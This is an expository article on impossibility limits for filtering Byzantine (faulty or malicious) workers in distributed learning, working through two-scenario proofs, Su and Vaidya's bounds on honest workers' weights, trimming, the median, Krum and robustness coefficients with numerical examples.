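# Impossibility limits on filtering faulty workers in distributed learning

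## Learning from workers that may lie

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A central computer, the server, keeps the model, while other machines, the workers, hold the data and do most of the computing. This makes it possible to train models that need more computing power than one machine can supply. It also lets data owners contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, a variant called federated learning. Distributed learning is vulnerable because the server builds the model from vectors that the workers compute and that it usually cannot check.

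Many methods try to filter out the bad vectors, and a body of proofs shows what no filter can do. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) posed the problem of optimising with faulty participants and proved an impossibility result for it. Many later proofs rest on one short argument, in which the same set of messages has two possible explanations.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe in their standard form. At the start of round t the server sends the current model xₜ, a list of d numbers, to all n workers. Each worker draws a sample from its data and computes a gradient, the direction in which its own loss (its measure of error) rises fastest. It sends this vector back as its update. The server feeds the n updates V₁, …, Vₙ into an aggregation rule F, a function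 that turns them into one vector, and moves the model a small step the other way:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γₜ is the step size, and in ordinary distributed training F is the plain average. The scheme has hardly changed since. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) analyses the same loop, along with a version in which each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients.

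The scheme assumes that the server is reliable and that every worker answers within the round. A worker therefore gains little by keeping silent. Blanchard and colleagues count a missing update as the zero vector, while Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, let the server remove the silent worker.

A worker that follows the protocol is honest, even if its data are unlike any other worker's. A worker that may send anything at all is Byzantine, a term from the older theory of fault-tolerant computing. Besides malice, *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs and poisoned data as causes. The theory treats all of these as the worst case: Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see what the others send and coordinate among themselves. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance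 in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) defends this assumption on the grounds that operators often cannot predict what a faulty machine will do, and a guarantee that assumes nothing about behaviour covers every behaviour. For impossibility results, the same assumption is a weakness, because a proof that needs an all-knowing adversary would reveal little about less capable ones, but the central argument below needs almost none of these powers.

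The designer of a method sets f, the number of Byzantine workers that the method must withstand. The number actually present, φ, is at most f and is not available to the server.

### Why the honest average is the target

If every worker were honest, the server would look for the model that minimises the average of all n losses. That aim is no longer meaningful when some workers are Byzantine, because the server may never learn a Byzantine worker's true loss, if it has one. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya illustrate the fault-free problem with a group choosing a meeting place. Each participant's loss is the cost of travelling there, and the best place minimises the total. If one participant gives a false address, the sensible aim is to find the best place for everyone who gave a true one.

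The target is therefore the average loss of the honest workers. Writing H for the set of honest workers and Lᵢ for the loss of worker i, the server wants the model x that minimises

(1/|H|) · Σ Lᵢ(x), summed over the workers i in H.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so within a single round the ideal output of the aggregation rule is the plain average of the honest updates. The term "honest average" covers both averages. Using it as the target is a choice, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) concede in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that other desirable properties of a rule would lead to other criteria. It is still the natural choice because training would have produced it if the faulty workers had never joined.

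### How one worker captures the plain average

If five workers train a model with a single parameter, each update is one number. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth worker is Byzantine and can bring the plain average of all five updates to −100 by sending −504.2, which makes the sum −500. The server then moves the parameter far in the wrong direction.

Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every linear rule, that is, every rule of the form λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ with fixed non-zero coefficients. To force the output U, Byzantine worker n sends

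Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁).

Unequal coefficients therefore give no protection. Setting λₙ to zero would stop the attack, but only someone who already knew which worker was faulty could do that. The faulty worker can also do damage without knowing the other updates. If the fifth worker had simply sent −500, the average would have been −99.16.

Non-linear rules do better, and three kinds recur in the literature. One is the median, which takes the middle value, or the middle value of each coordinate if the updates are vectors. In the example, it returns 1.0. If n > 2f, the median lies between values that honest workers sent, because f Byzantine values are too few to fill either half of the list.

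The trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the n − 2f that remain. With f = 1, it drops −504.2 and 1.2 and also returns 1.0.

Distance-based selection scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and keeps the one or few with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, keeps only one, and here it returns 1.0 after breaking a tie with 1.1.

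The last two kinds of rule need a value for f before they can run, but the median does not. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) point out this advantage over Krum in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*.

### One set of messages, two explanations

All three rules do very well in this example, but it is an easy case because the four honest updates nearly agree and the forged one is far from them. When honest workers have different data, their updates will differ too, which makes forged updates harder to filter out.

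Suppose five workers send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the method must withstand one Byzantine worker (f = 1). All five workers may be honest, with the fifth holding unusual data, perhaps the only examples of some rare case. The honest average is then 2. Alternatively, the fifth worker may be Byzantine and have made up the 10, in which case the honest average is 0. Both are possible, since f = 1 allows for one Byzantine worker or none.

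The aggregation rule receives the same five numbers under both explanations, so it returns the same output. If it returns 0, it is exactly right under the forgery explanation but off by 2 if all the workers are honest. If it returns 2, the errors are reversed. The best compromise is 1, which is off by 1 under both explanations. No other formula has a smaller worst-case error, and even a randomized rule has an average error of at least 1 under one of the two explanations.

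*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) illustrates the two-scenario argument with a "weird" update. The server should ignore the update if it is an attack, but if it comes from an honest worker with rare data, it may be among the most valuable of the round. The malicious and honest updates can be identical, so no test on the updates alone can separate them.

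A long training run need not expose Byzantine workers. The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues compares two scenarios that differ only in who is honest. In one, every worker is honest, but a minority have a loss whose minimum lies away from everyone else's. In the other, that minority is Byzantine and behaves in every round as if it had that loss. Its members send consistent messages across rounds and do not need to know what anyone else sends. Because the server receives the same messages in both scenarios throughout training, collecting more gradients does not reduce the resulting error.

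Byzantine workers can also copy an honest worker. In the same paper's "mimic" attack, they all repeat one honest worker's updates, which gives that worker's data far too much influence. A copy passes every test that the original passes. The experiment trained 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, to recognise handwritten digits. Under the attack, Krum reached about 90% accuracy when all workers drew on the same mix of data, but only about 37% when the data differed between workers. The plain average reached about 93% in both cases, so Krum was less accurate than no defence against this attack.

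The error in the two-scenario argument grows with the distance between the two candidate answers. If the 10 is replaced by 1,000, the honest average is either 200 or 0, which leaves an error of at least 100. Any promise of accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how far honest workers can differ. Allouah and colleagues state that no meaningful guarantee is possible without one.

### Why honest workers must be in the majority

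If half or more of the workers are Byzantine, even a limit on how much honest workers differ does not help. Suppose four workers send 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, and two of them are Byzantine (f = 2). Either the first pair is honest and the answer is 0, or the second pair is honest and the answer is 1,000. The honest workers agree perfectly in both cases, so the limit rules out neither. The error is also unbounded, because the Byzantine pair could have sent any number.

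Liu, Gupta and Vaidya prove this limit for deterministic methods using two workers, one of them possibly Byzantine. Suppose a method guarantees an answer within distance 3 of the honest one. Worker 1 reports a loss with its minimum at 0, and worker 2 reports a loss with its minimum at 7. If worker 1 is honest, the output must lie between −3 and 3. If worker 2 is honest, it must lie between 4 and 10, and no number lies in both ranges. The same argument rules out a looser guarantee, because the Byzantine worker can place its minimum more than twice the guaranteed distance away.

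Any two candidate sets of n − f honest workers share at least n − 2f members, and these shared workers limit how far apart the two possible answers can be. With n = 5 and f = 1, the sets share at least three workers. At f = n/2, they may share none, and the two answers can be arbitrarily far apart.

A guarantee becomes possible when fewer than half of the workers are faulty (f < n/2). If two of five workers are faulty and three send the same value, at least one of those three is honest. So if the honest workers all agree, a rule that returns the majority value returns theirs, and Bareilles and colleagues expect any reasonable rule to do the same. They also show that a rule can keep its distance to the honest average within a fixed multiple of the honest spread only if n − 2f > 0. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*,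 call f < n/2 the optimal tolerance threshold. This threshold applies to training with a trusted server. Without one, the usual way of simulating the server requires f < n/3.

### Three things a guarantee can count

An honest majority makes some guarantee possible, but the guarantee differs between papers, and a rule can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the earlier example, where the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and the forged −504.2, Krum returns 1.0.

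The simplest measure of a filter is how many honest updates it keeps. Krum keeps one of four, while the plain average keeps all four but returns −100, so a high count means little unless the filter also removes the forged updates. The count still matters because a discarded honest update may be the only one that reflects a certain kind of data.

A subtler measure is the number of honest workers with positive weight in the result. It asks whether the output minimises some weighted average of the honest losses, and how many of the weights are above zero. Let each worker's loss be the squared distance from its own number. The minimiser is then the weighted average of the numbers, and

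1.0 = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.2.

Krum's output can be written as a weighted average of the honest updates in which all four workers have positive weight, even though Krum discarded three of those updates. No choice of weights gives the plain average of −100, because every weighted average of the honest numbers lies between 0.9 and 1.2. A positive weight can be as small as one in a billion, so this kind of guarantee usually also sets a minimum weight, and at most |H| − f of the weights can be certain to reach it.

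Most recent work measures a rule's error by the distance from its output to the honest average. Krum's output of 1.0 is 0.05 from the honest average of 1.05. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the honest updates vary, so Ruan and colleagues, among others, divide the squared distance (0.0025) by the variance of the honest updates (0.0125), which gives 0.2 here. The rule's robustness coefficient, κ, is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible inputs.

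These measures can diverge even when every worker is honest. Suppose five honest workers send the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The trimmed mean with f = 1 keeps three of the five updates and returns 0, which differs from the honest average by 2. That output is consistent with positive weight for four of the five workers. The impossibility results cover the measures in turn, beginning with the weights.

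## How many honest workers can be sure to count

A method that withstands f Byzantine workers can guarantee positive weight to at most |H| − f of the |H| honest workers. Su and Vaidya prove this limit in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* and give a method that reaches it.

The training problem has one parameter x, so the gradient is just the derivative. Each worker i has a convex loss hᵢ(x), so its derivative never falls as x rises. The derivative is continuous, negative to the left of the minimum and positive to the right. The workers exchange messages directly, which requires n > 3f. If all workers receive the same version of every message, n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough. This is also enough with a trusted server, because the server receives only one message from each worker.

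### Three versions of the problem

The strictest version asks for the minimum of the honest average loss, in which all honest workers have equal shares. A much looser version lets the shares differ. It asks only that the output minimise

Σ αᵢ hᵢ(x), summed over the workers i in H,

for some weights αᵢ that are zero or positive and add up to 1. With one parameter, an output passes this test exactly when it lies between the smallest and the largest honest minimum. Outside that range, all honest derivatives have the same sign, so no weighted sum of them can be zero. Inside it, the output is either some honest worker's minimum or has honest minima on both sides, and then the positive and negative derivatives can balance. The test is weak because all the weight may go to one worker. An output that suits a single honest worker and ignores the rest still passes.

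The third version rules this out by requiring at least γ honest workers to each have a weight above a threshold β. In all three versions, a method succeeds only if it meets the requirement for every set of honest losses and every behaviour of the Byzantine workers.

A method returns only a value of x and does not set these weights. Someone who knows which workers are honest must work them out afterwards, by looking for a weighted average of the honest losses that this value minimises. More than one set of weights may work. Suppose three honest workers have the losses (x − 1)², (x − 2)² and (x − 3)², and the method returns 2. This value minimises the average with equal weights of 1/3, but also with the weights 1/2, 0, 1/2 and the weights 0, 1, 0. The guarantee requires only that one suitable set exists.

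The count matters most when workers hold different data. Su and Vaidya, in *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Optimization*, the 2021 journal version, treat the weights as a measure of fairness and of how much each worker's information contributes to the decision. If all workers draw their data from the same source, losing a few makes little difference because the others hold much the same information.

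### Why no method finds the honest average

The proof for the strictest version needs only one Byzantine worker. With n = 4 and f = 1, let the four losses be

(x + 1)², x² + 2, x² + 3 and (x − 1)².

The constants 2 and 3 keep the middle losses distinct without moving their minima, so the four minima lie at −1, 0, 0 and 1. If worker 4 is Byzantine, the average of the honest losses has its minimum at −1/3. If worker 1 is Byzantine, the minimum is at +1/3. In both scenarios, the Byzantine worker follows the protocol with an invented loss, so the messages and the output are the same. The output cannot equal both −1/3 and +1/3.

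Su and Vaidya reach the contradiction by a slightly longer argument that they use again later. The output must lie within the range of the honest minima, which is −1 to 0 in one scenario and 0 to 1 in the other, and only 0 is in both ranges. But at x = 0 the honest derivatives add up to 2 in the first scenario and −2 in the second, so 0 does not minimise the honest average in either.

With n workers, the same construction puts the two correct answers at −1/(n − 1) and +1/(n − 1). For 101 workers, an output of 0 would be off by only 0.01. The theorem therefore rules out an exact answer but does not imply that the error must be large. However, the problem does not limit the distance between the outer minima, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

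### Why f honest workers can lose all their weight

For the version with a floor, take n = 7 and f = 2, and suppose that two workers really are Byzantine (φ = 2). Each loss has the form (x − c)², with its minimum at c. The seven minima are

1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 6 and 7.

If workers 6 and 7 are Byzantine, the honest minima run from 1 to 3, and the output must lie in that range. If workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine, the honest minima run from 3 to 7. The messages are again the same in both scenarios, so the output must lie in both ranges, and only 3 does. A randomised method must also output 3, because its output must lie in both ranges every time.

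Now return to the scenario in which workers 6 and 7 are Byzantine. The derivative of (x − c)² is 2(x − c), so at x = 3 the honest derivatives are 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0. If 3 minimises a weighted average of the honest losses, then

4α₁ + 2α₂ + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.

Weights cannot be negative, so α₁ and α₂ must both be zero. At most |H| − f = 3 of the five honest workers can therefore have positive weight. Lowering the threshold β does not raise this number, because the other two weights are exactly zero. The general proof places the minima in the same pattern, with f workers on one side of a large group and φ on the other.

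The number of honest workers that can get zero weight depends on f, the number of faults the method must withstand, even if fewer workers are faulty. Suppose that f = 2 and all seven workers are honest, with minima at 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The method must output 3, because workers 1 and 2 could be Byzantine, and then every honest minimum would be at 3. Workers 1 and 2 therefore get zero weight even though neither is faulty. Since |H| = n − φ, the number of honest workers guaranteed to count is n − φ − f. For n = 7 and f = 2, that is five of seven honest workers when φ = 0, four of six when φ = 1, and three of five when φ = 2.

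In these examples, the workers whose minima lie away from the main group lose their weight. In a real training run, those would be the workers with unusual data.

### Balancing the derivatives that remain

The method that reaches the limit filters derivatives. Every worker first broadcasts a complete description of its loss, so all workers hold the same list of n losses. For any candidate x, they compute the n derivatives and discard the f largest positive ones and the f most negative ones, or all the derivatives of a given sign if there are fewer than f. The output is a value of x at which the remaining derivatives sum to zero.

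There is always a value of x at which the trimmed sum is zero. None of the derivatives decreases as x increases, and Su and Vaidya prove that the trimmed sum never decreases either and is continuous. At the (f + 1)-th minimum from the left, at most f derivatives are positive. The method discards all of these, so the trimmed sum is at most zero. Likewise, the trimmed sum is at least zero at the (f + 1)-th minimum from the right. It must therefore equal zero at one of these two points or somewhere between them.

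For the minima 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 6 and 7, the derivatives at x = 3 are 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, −6 and −8. The method discards the two largest, 4 and 2, and the two smallest, −6 and −8. Three zeros remain, so the output is 3, as the impossibility proof requires.

When every loss has the form (x − c)², the output is the trimmed mean of the minima. This does not hold in general, because a steep loss has larger derivatives than a shallow one at the same distance from its minimum. A simpler variant discards exactly f derivatives at each end, whatever their signs, and has the same guarantees.

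### How honest values stand in for forged ones

The trimming does not remove every forged derivative. A Byzantine worker can choose a loss whose derivative falls in the middle of the list, where it survives. Suppose again that n = 7 and f = φ = 2. The honest minima are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10, and the Byzantine workers report minima at 5 and 6. Sorted, the seven minima are

0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

The output is 5, the average of the middle three. Two of the three losses left after trimming at 5 are forged, but 5 also minimises a weighted average of the honest losses in which every honest worker has positive weight.

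At x = 5, the surviving honest worker, with its minimum at 4, has the derivative 2. The forged losses contribute 0 and −2, or −2 in total. Among the discarded derivatives, the honest workers at 0 and 1 have 10 and 8, a total of 18, and the honest workers at 9 and 10 have −8 and −10, a total of −18. The forged total of −2 lies between 18 and −18, so a mixture of the two honest totals can reproduce it:

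(4/9) × 18 + (5/9) × (−18) = −2.

Replace the forged losses by this mixture, and the sum of derivatives at x = 5 is still zero, but now it contains only honest losses. The worker at 4 has a weight of 1, the workers at 0 and 1 have 4/9 each, and the workers at 9 and 10 have 5/9 each. These add up to 3. Divided by 3, they become 9/27 for the worker at 4, 4/27 for each of the two on the left and 5/27 for each of the two on the right. The weighted average of the honest minima is then

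(9 × 4 + 4 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 9 + 5 × 10) / 27 = 135/27 = 5.

The argument works for any convex losses, because a forged derivative survives only if enough honest derivatives lie above and below it. Let θ be the number of forged derivatives among the n − 2f survivors. The discarded group at either end then contains at most φ − θ forged derivatives. Each group has f members, so at least f − φ + θ of them are honest. This is at least θ, so both groups contain enough honest derivatives to stand in for the forged survivors.

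If φ is smaller than f, each side has more stand-ins than there are forged survivors to replace. No derivative in the upper group can be negative, since all the survivors would then be negative too and could not add up to zero. Likewise, none in the lower group can be positive. The extra stand-ins therefore cannot lower the upper total or raise the lower one. The total of the forged survivors still lies between the two honest totals, so some weighted average of those two equals it.

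Let the mixture take a share ζ of the upper honest total and 1 − ζ of the lower one. Before scaling, each honest survivor has weight 1, each upper stand-in has ζ and each lower stand-in has 1 − ζ. Together these come to

(n − 2f − θ) + (f − φ + θ) = n − φ − f = |H| − f.

Either ζ or 1 − ζ is at least 1/2. The honest survivors and stand-ins on that side total |H| − f workers, and each has a weight of at least 1/(2(|H| − f)) after scaling. In the example, this threshold is 1/6. The workers at 4, 9 and 10 reach it, while those at 0 and 1 have weights of 4/27, just below it.

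### Surviving updates and positive weights are different counts

In this example, trimming reduces the seven derivatives to three. Both forged ones may be among them, so only one honest derivative is sure to survive. At least three honest workers are still sure to receive positive weight, so the filter is more useful than it looks when only surviving honest derivatives are counted. In general, if f of the n workers are Byzantine, n − 3f honest derivatives are sure to survive and n − 2f honest workers are sure to receive positive weight.

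The difference between a derivative surviving trimming and a worker counting can decide whether a guarantee seems worth having. With n = 31 and f = φ = 10, trimming leaves 11 derivatives, of which ten may be forged. Only one honest derivative is sure to survive, but 11 of the 21 honest workers are sure to count.

A discarded honest update still affects the result because it helps determine which values survive. In the original example, the forged values 5 and 6 survived because the honest workers' minima at 9 and 10 were the two largest values and were discarded. If those two workers had both had their minima at 4.5, the sorted list would have been 0, 1, 4, 4.5, 4.5, 5 and 6. The forged values would then have been the two largest and dropped out, making the output about 4.33 instead of 5.

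### How much weight each worker gets

If |H| − f workers each have at least the threshold weight β, then β is at most 1/(|H| − f), because the weights add up to 1. The guarantee of 1/(2(|H| − f)) is half of this bound.

Su and Vaidya also prove that at least |H| − f of the weights can be made as large as 1/n. They do this by finding a better set of weights for the same output. In the example, the derivatives of the four outer honest workers at x = 5 are 10, 8, −8 and −10, which add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all four weights leaves the minimum at 5.

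Weights of 1 for the worker at 4 and 1/9 for each of the workers at 9 and 10 balance their derivatives, since 2 + (1/9) × (−18) = 0. Adding 1 to the weights of all four outer workers and scaling the five weights to sum to 1 gives 9/47 each to the workers at 0, 1 and 4, and 10/47 each to those at 9 and 10. All five weights exceed 1/7 and are close to the equal share of 1/5. This improves only the description of the output, and leaves the method and the output unchanged.

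The proportion of faulty workers determines which of the two thresholds is higher. For n = 7 and f = φ = 2, they are 1/6 and 1/7, so the first is higher. For n = 100 and f = φ = 10, they are 1/160 and 1/100, so the second is higher. The second threshold, 1/n, is at least as high as the first whenever n > 4f.

The best possible threshold is still unknown. In the journal version, Su and Vaidya guarantee 1/(2(|H| − f)) when every pair of workers can communicate, and they leave open whether any value between that and the upper bound is achievable. The 2015 method's 1/n guarantee already covers part of this gap. With n = 100 and f = φ = 10, 80 workers are sure to count. The journal version guarantees each of them 1/160, the 2015 method guarantees 1/100, and no method can guarantee all of them more than 1/80. It is also unknown how far the threshold could rise if a method guaranteed weight to fewer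 workers.

### Sending derivatives instead of whole losses

Su and Vaidya acknowledge that broadcasting a complete loss is impractical. With a large data set, it could amount to sending the data. They therefore also give versions that run in rounds, as ordinary training does. In each round, every worker sends only its derivative at the current x. The workers then trim the list of derivatives and move x a small step against the sum of those that remain. The step sizes keep shrinking, but their sum is infinite.

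One of these versions records every past x and every derivative received, which makes some forgeries detectable. The derivative of a convex loss never falls as x rises, so a worker that sent 5 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2 must be Byzantine. A worker whose derivative exceeds a limit known in advance must also be Byzantine. The other workers remove any such worker and start again with n − 1 workers and f − 1 possible faults.

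Detecting and removing Byzantine workers increases the number of honest workers that are sure to count. With n = 7 and f = φ = 2, that number is three at first. After the removal of one Byzantine worker, five honest workers remain and the method only has to withstand one fault, so four of them are sure to count.

A Byzantine worker can avoid detection by sending derivatives that are consistent from round to round. Su and Vaidya prove that some convex loss then fits everything it has sent, so the analysis can treat it as a worker that follows the protocol with an invented loss. The impossibility proofs already assume this behaviour, so checking workers' records for inconsistencies removes cruder forgeries but cannot raise the limit on how many honest workers are sure to count.

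Storing the whole history takes memory, but simply dropping the records weakens the guarantee, because a Byzantine worker can then send derivatives that fit no single convex loss. If the workers average the derivatives that survive the trimming, only n − 2f weights are guaranteed to be at least 1/(2(n − f)). When exactly f workers are Byzantine, n − 2f equals |H| − f, so the guarantee covers as many workers as it would with the full history. When all seven workers in the earlier example are honest, it covers three workers instead of five.

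Having each worker take the midpoint between the largest and smallest survivors, instead of averaging all of them, restores the full number. This guarantees |H| − f weights of at least 1/(2(|H| − f)) without any records. The distance from the values of x to the set of acceptable outputs is guaranteed to shrink to zero, but the values need not settle on one point.

### The median as a cheaper method

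All of these methods need a broadcast protocol that forces each worker to send the same message to everyone, which can take a lot of communication without a server. Su and Vaidya also analyse a method that needs much less. Each worker minimises its own loss and sends only the location of the minimum. The workers take the median of the values they receive, then run a single agreement protocol so that they all end with the same output. The method doesn't require the losses to be differentiable everywhere.

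This method guarantees ⌈n/2⌉ − φ weights of at least 1/(2|H|), where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. At least ⌈n/2⌉ of the reported minima lie at or below the median, which is the output, and at most φ of these are forged. So at least ⌈n/2⌉ − φ honest minima lie at or below the output, and by the same reasoning at least as many lie at or above it. The derivatives on the two sides have opposite signs, so some weighted average of them is zero, and at least one side has half or more of the weight in that average.

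For n = 7 and φ = 2, the guaranteed number is two, one below the limit, and the median can perform this badly. Suppose the honest minima are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 and the two forged minima are both −5. The median of all seven is 0. At that point, the three honest workers with minima at 1 have negative derivatives and no honest worker has a positive one, so those three, a majority of the honest workers, must have zero weight.

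Trimming derivatives does better on the same input. If all losses have the form (x − c)², the middle three minima are at 0, 0 and 1, so the output is 1/3. This lies strictly between the two honest groups, so all five honest workers can have positive weight. The average of the honest workers' losses has its minimum at 0.6.

The following table gives the guaranteed numbers for n = 7 and f = 2.

| Byzantine workers present (φ) | Honest workers | Sure of positive weight: trimming whole losses | Sure of positive weight: averaging trimmed derivatives, no records | Sure of positive weight: median of minima | Honest updates sure to survive trimming |
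|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The median guarantees weight to fewer honest workers than trimming whole losses does, and the gap is wider when n is large and few workers are faulty. With n = 100 and f = φ = 10, trimming guarantees weight to 80 of the 90 honest workers, and the median to 40.

### What the later versions changed

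The limit of |H| − f has not changed since 2015. Su and Vaidya presented it at a control conference in *Multi-agent optimization in the presence of Byzantine adversaries* (2016). In the same month, *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2016) described a method that runs in rounds, stores very little and still reaches the limit with weights of at least 1/(2(|H| − f)).

*Fault-Tolerant Distributed Optimization (Part IV)* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) and the journal version extend the midpoint method to networks with missing links. The journal version also drops the broadcast protocol, so a Byzantine worker can send different values to different neighbours. Honest workers then exchange and trim both their current estimates of x and their derivatives.

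Su and Vaidya later changed one detail of the problem's definition, requiring weights of at least β where the 2015 report requires weights above β. The newer wording fits the proofs better because, when the mixture of stand-ins is exactly half and half, the weights that the proof constructs for them equal β.

### Where the limit applies

The theorem limits what a method can guarantee for every possible set of losses, but more honest workers may count in a particular run. With honest minima at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10, all five workers counted even though two forged losses survived. The worst case requires a group of honest workers to agree exactly while other honest workers' minima fall to one side. The theorem also assumes nothing about how the losses are related. Su and Vaidya note that the limit may not hold if the losses have additional structure, such as overlap.

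The impossibility results also apply to more than one parameter. Liu points out that if no method can find the honest average for one parameter, none can do so in general for many. The proof for the weights extends too, because adding a term y² to every loss introduces a second parameter y without changing the conflict over x. Allowing non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, doesn't avoid the results, because a method that had to handle both convex and non-convex losses would still have to handle the convex ones in the proofs.

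The methods do not carry over as easily. They sort derivatives from largest to smallest, and vectors have no such order. They also rely on convexity, because the derivatives of a non-convex loss can balance at a point that is not a minimum. Finally, the analysis assumes that each honest worker computes its derivative exactly, but workers in large training runs estimate it from a sample of their data.

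Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit how far the output can be from the honest average. If the honest workers' losses have minima at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10, their average loss has its minimum at 4.8. Two Byzantine workers can lower the output to 5/3, the average of 0, 1 and 4, by reporting minima far to the left, or raise it to 23/3, the average of 4, 9 and 10, by reporting minima far to the right. In both cases, three honest workers have a weight of 1/3 each, twice the guaranteed threshold. If all the honest minima were 1,000 times as large, the weights would stay the same, but the Byzantine workers could move the output across a range of 6,000 instead of 6.

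## Choosing which updates to keep: Krum and MultiKrum

Updates with many parameters cannot simply be sorted, so a common approach is to keep some of the n updates and average them. A short counting argument, the author's own, gives the number of honest updates that such a filter is sure to keep.

Suppose the filter keeps m updates, where m is at least f, and any f workers may be Byzantine. At most f of the kept updates are forged, so at least m − f are honest. If honest updates can take any value, no filter can guarantee more. Whichever m updates it keeps, the messages cannot rule out that f of them came from Byzantine workers, which would leave exactly m − f honest updates.

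A filter that keeps n − f updates therefore keeps at least n − 2f honest ones. With n = 10 and f = 3, it keeps seven updates, at least four of them honest. Trimming keeps n − 2f derivatives, so by the same reasoning at least n − 3f are honest, as found earlier. A filter that keeps f or fewer updates may keep no honest ones.

This count is a poor measure of the output's quality. Suppose again that four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05, and that a Byzantine worker copies the second by sending 1.0. A filter that keeps all five updates returns 1.04. A filter that keeps only 1.2 excludes the Byzantine update, but its output is 15 times as far from the honest average. Copies do more harm when honest updates differ widely, as in the mimic attack. Even then, the harm depends on how far the copied update is from the honest average, which the count doesn't measure.

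### A limit on accuracy for every rule

The robustness coefficient κ measures that distance directly. The underlying definition comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Take any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them, and let x̄ be the average of the updates in S. A rule F is robust with coefficient κ if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summed over the updates i in S,

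where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The inequality must hold for every S because any n − f workers may be the honest ones. The definition assumes exactly f Byzantine workers, so it does not cover a wrong value of f.

Many values of κ can satisfy this inequality for the same rule, and Bareilles and colleagues take the smallest, which is the worst-case ratio described earlier. The square root of κ is the maximum distance between the output and the honest average, measured in standard deviations of the honest updates. If κ = 4, the output can be up to two standard deviations away. A lower κ means a lower error floor for a whole training run.

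No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with another two-scenario argument. In it, n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the workers that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest updates are all 0 and have zero variance. The right side of the inequality is then zero, so the output must be exactly 0.

Now suppose that f of the workers that sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest updates are n − 2f zeros and f ones, with an average of f/(n − f) and a variance of f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The output is still 0, so its squared distance from the honest average is f²/(n − f)². Dividing this by the variance gives f/(n − 2f).

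For n = 10 and f = 3, the honest average in the second scenario is 3/7 and the limit is 0.75. For n = 100 and f = 10, the limit is 0.125. The limit grows without bound as the share of faulty workers approaches one half.

κ treats this conflict more strictly than the earlier example with the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, where the best compromise was an output of 1. A rule with a finite κ cannot compromise there. Four of the five updates agree, and those four may be the honest ones, so it must return 0.

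### How Krum picks one update

Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can defeat the natural rule of choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose five honest workers send 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. One Byzantine worker sends 1,000 and the other sends 167.5, which is the average of all seven updates. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule chooses 167.5. Its sum is about 832,000, while every honest update has a sum above 1,025,000.

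Krum avoids this problem by ignoring distant updates. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up their squared distances. This sum is the update's score, and Krum returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, each score uses the three nearest neighbours. The update 1.00 scores 0.015, while 167.5 scores about 83,000 because even its nearest neighbours are far away.

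The server could instead search for the group of n − f updates with the smallest diameter. Blanchard and colleagues reject this because the number of groups grows too fast. With n = 100 and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups. Krum needs only the distances between pairs of updates, and its running time is proportional to n² times the number of parameters.

The original analysis requires n > 2f + 2. Later analyses require only n > 2f. They score each update by the average, rather than the sum, of its squared distances to its n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself at distance zero. The bounds below use this version.

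### Why a forged update cannot stray far

Krum may well return a forged update, but only one that is close to many honest updates. An honest update's n − f nearest updates are at least as close to it as the n − f honest updates are, so its score is no higher than its average squared distance to the honest updates. Averaged over all honest updates, that distance is exactly twice their variance. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, so that update's score is also at most twice the honest variance.

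Second, the winner's n − f nearest updates must include at least n − 2f honest ones, because two groups of n − f out of n always overlap by at least that many. A low score thus places the winner near n − 2f honest updates, which cannot all be far from the honest average. Bareilles and colleagues turn these two steps into the bound

κ ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f),

where (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83. Allouah and colleagues had proved the same bound with 6 in place of 5.83.

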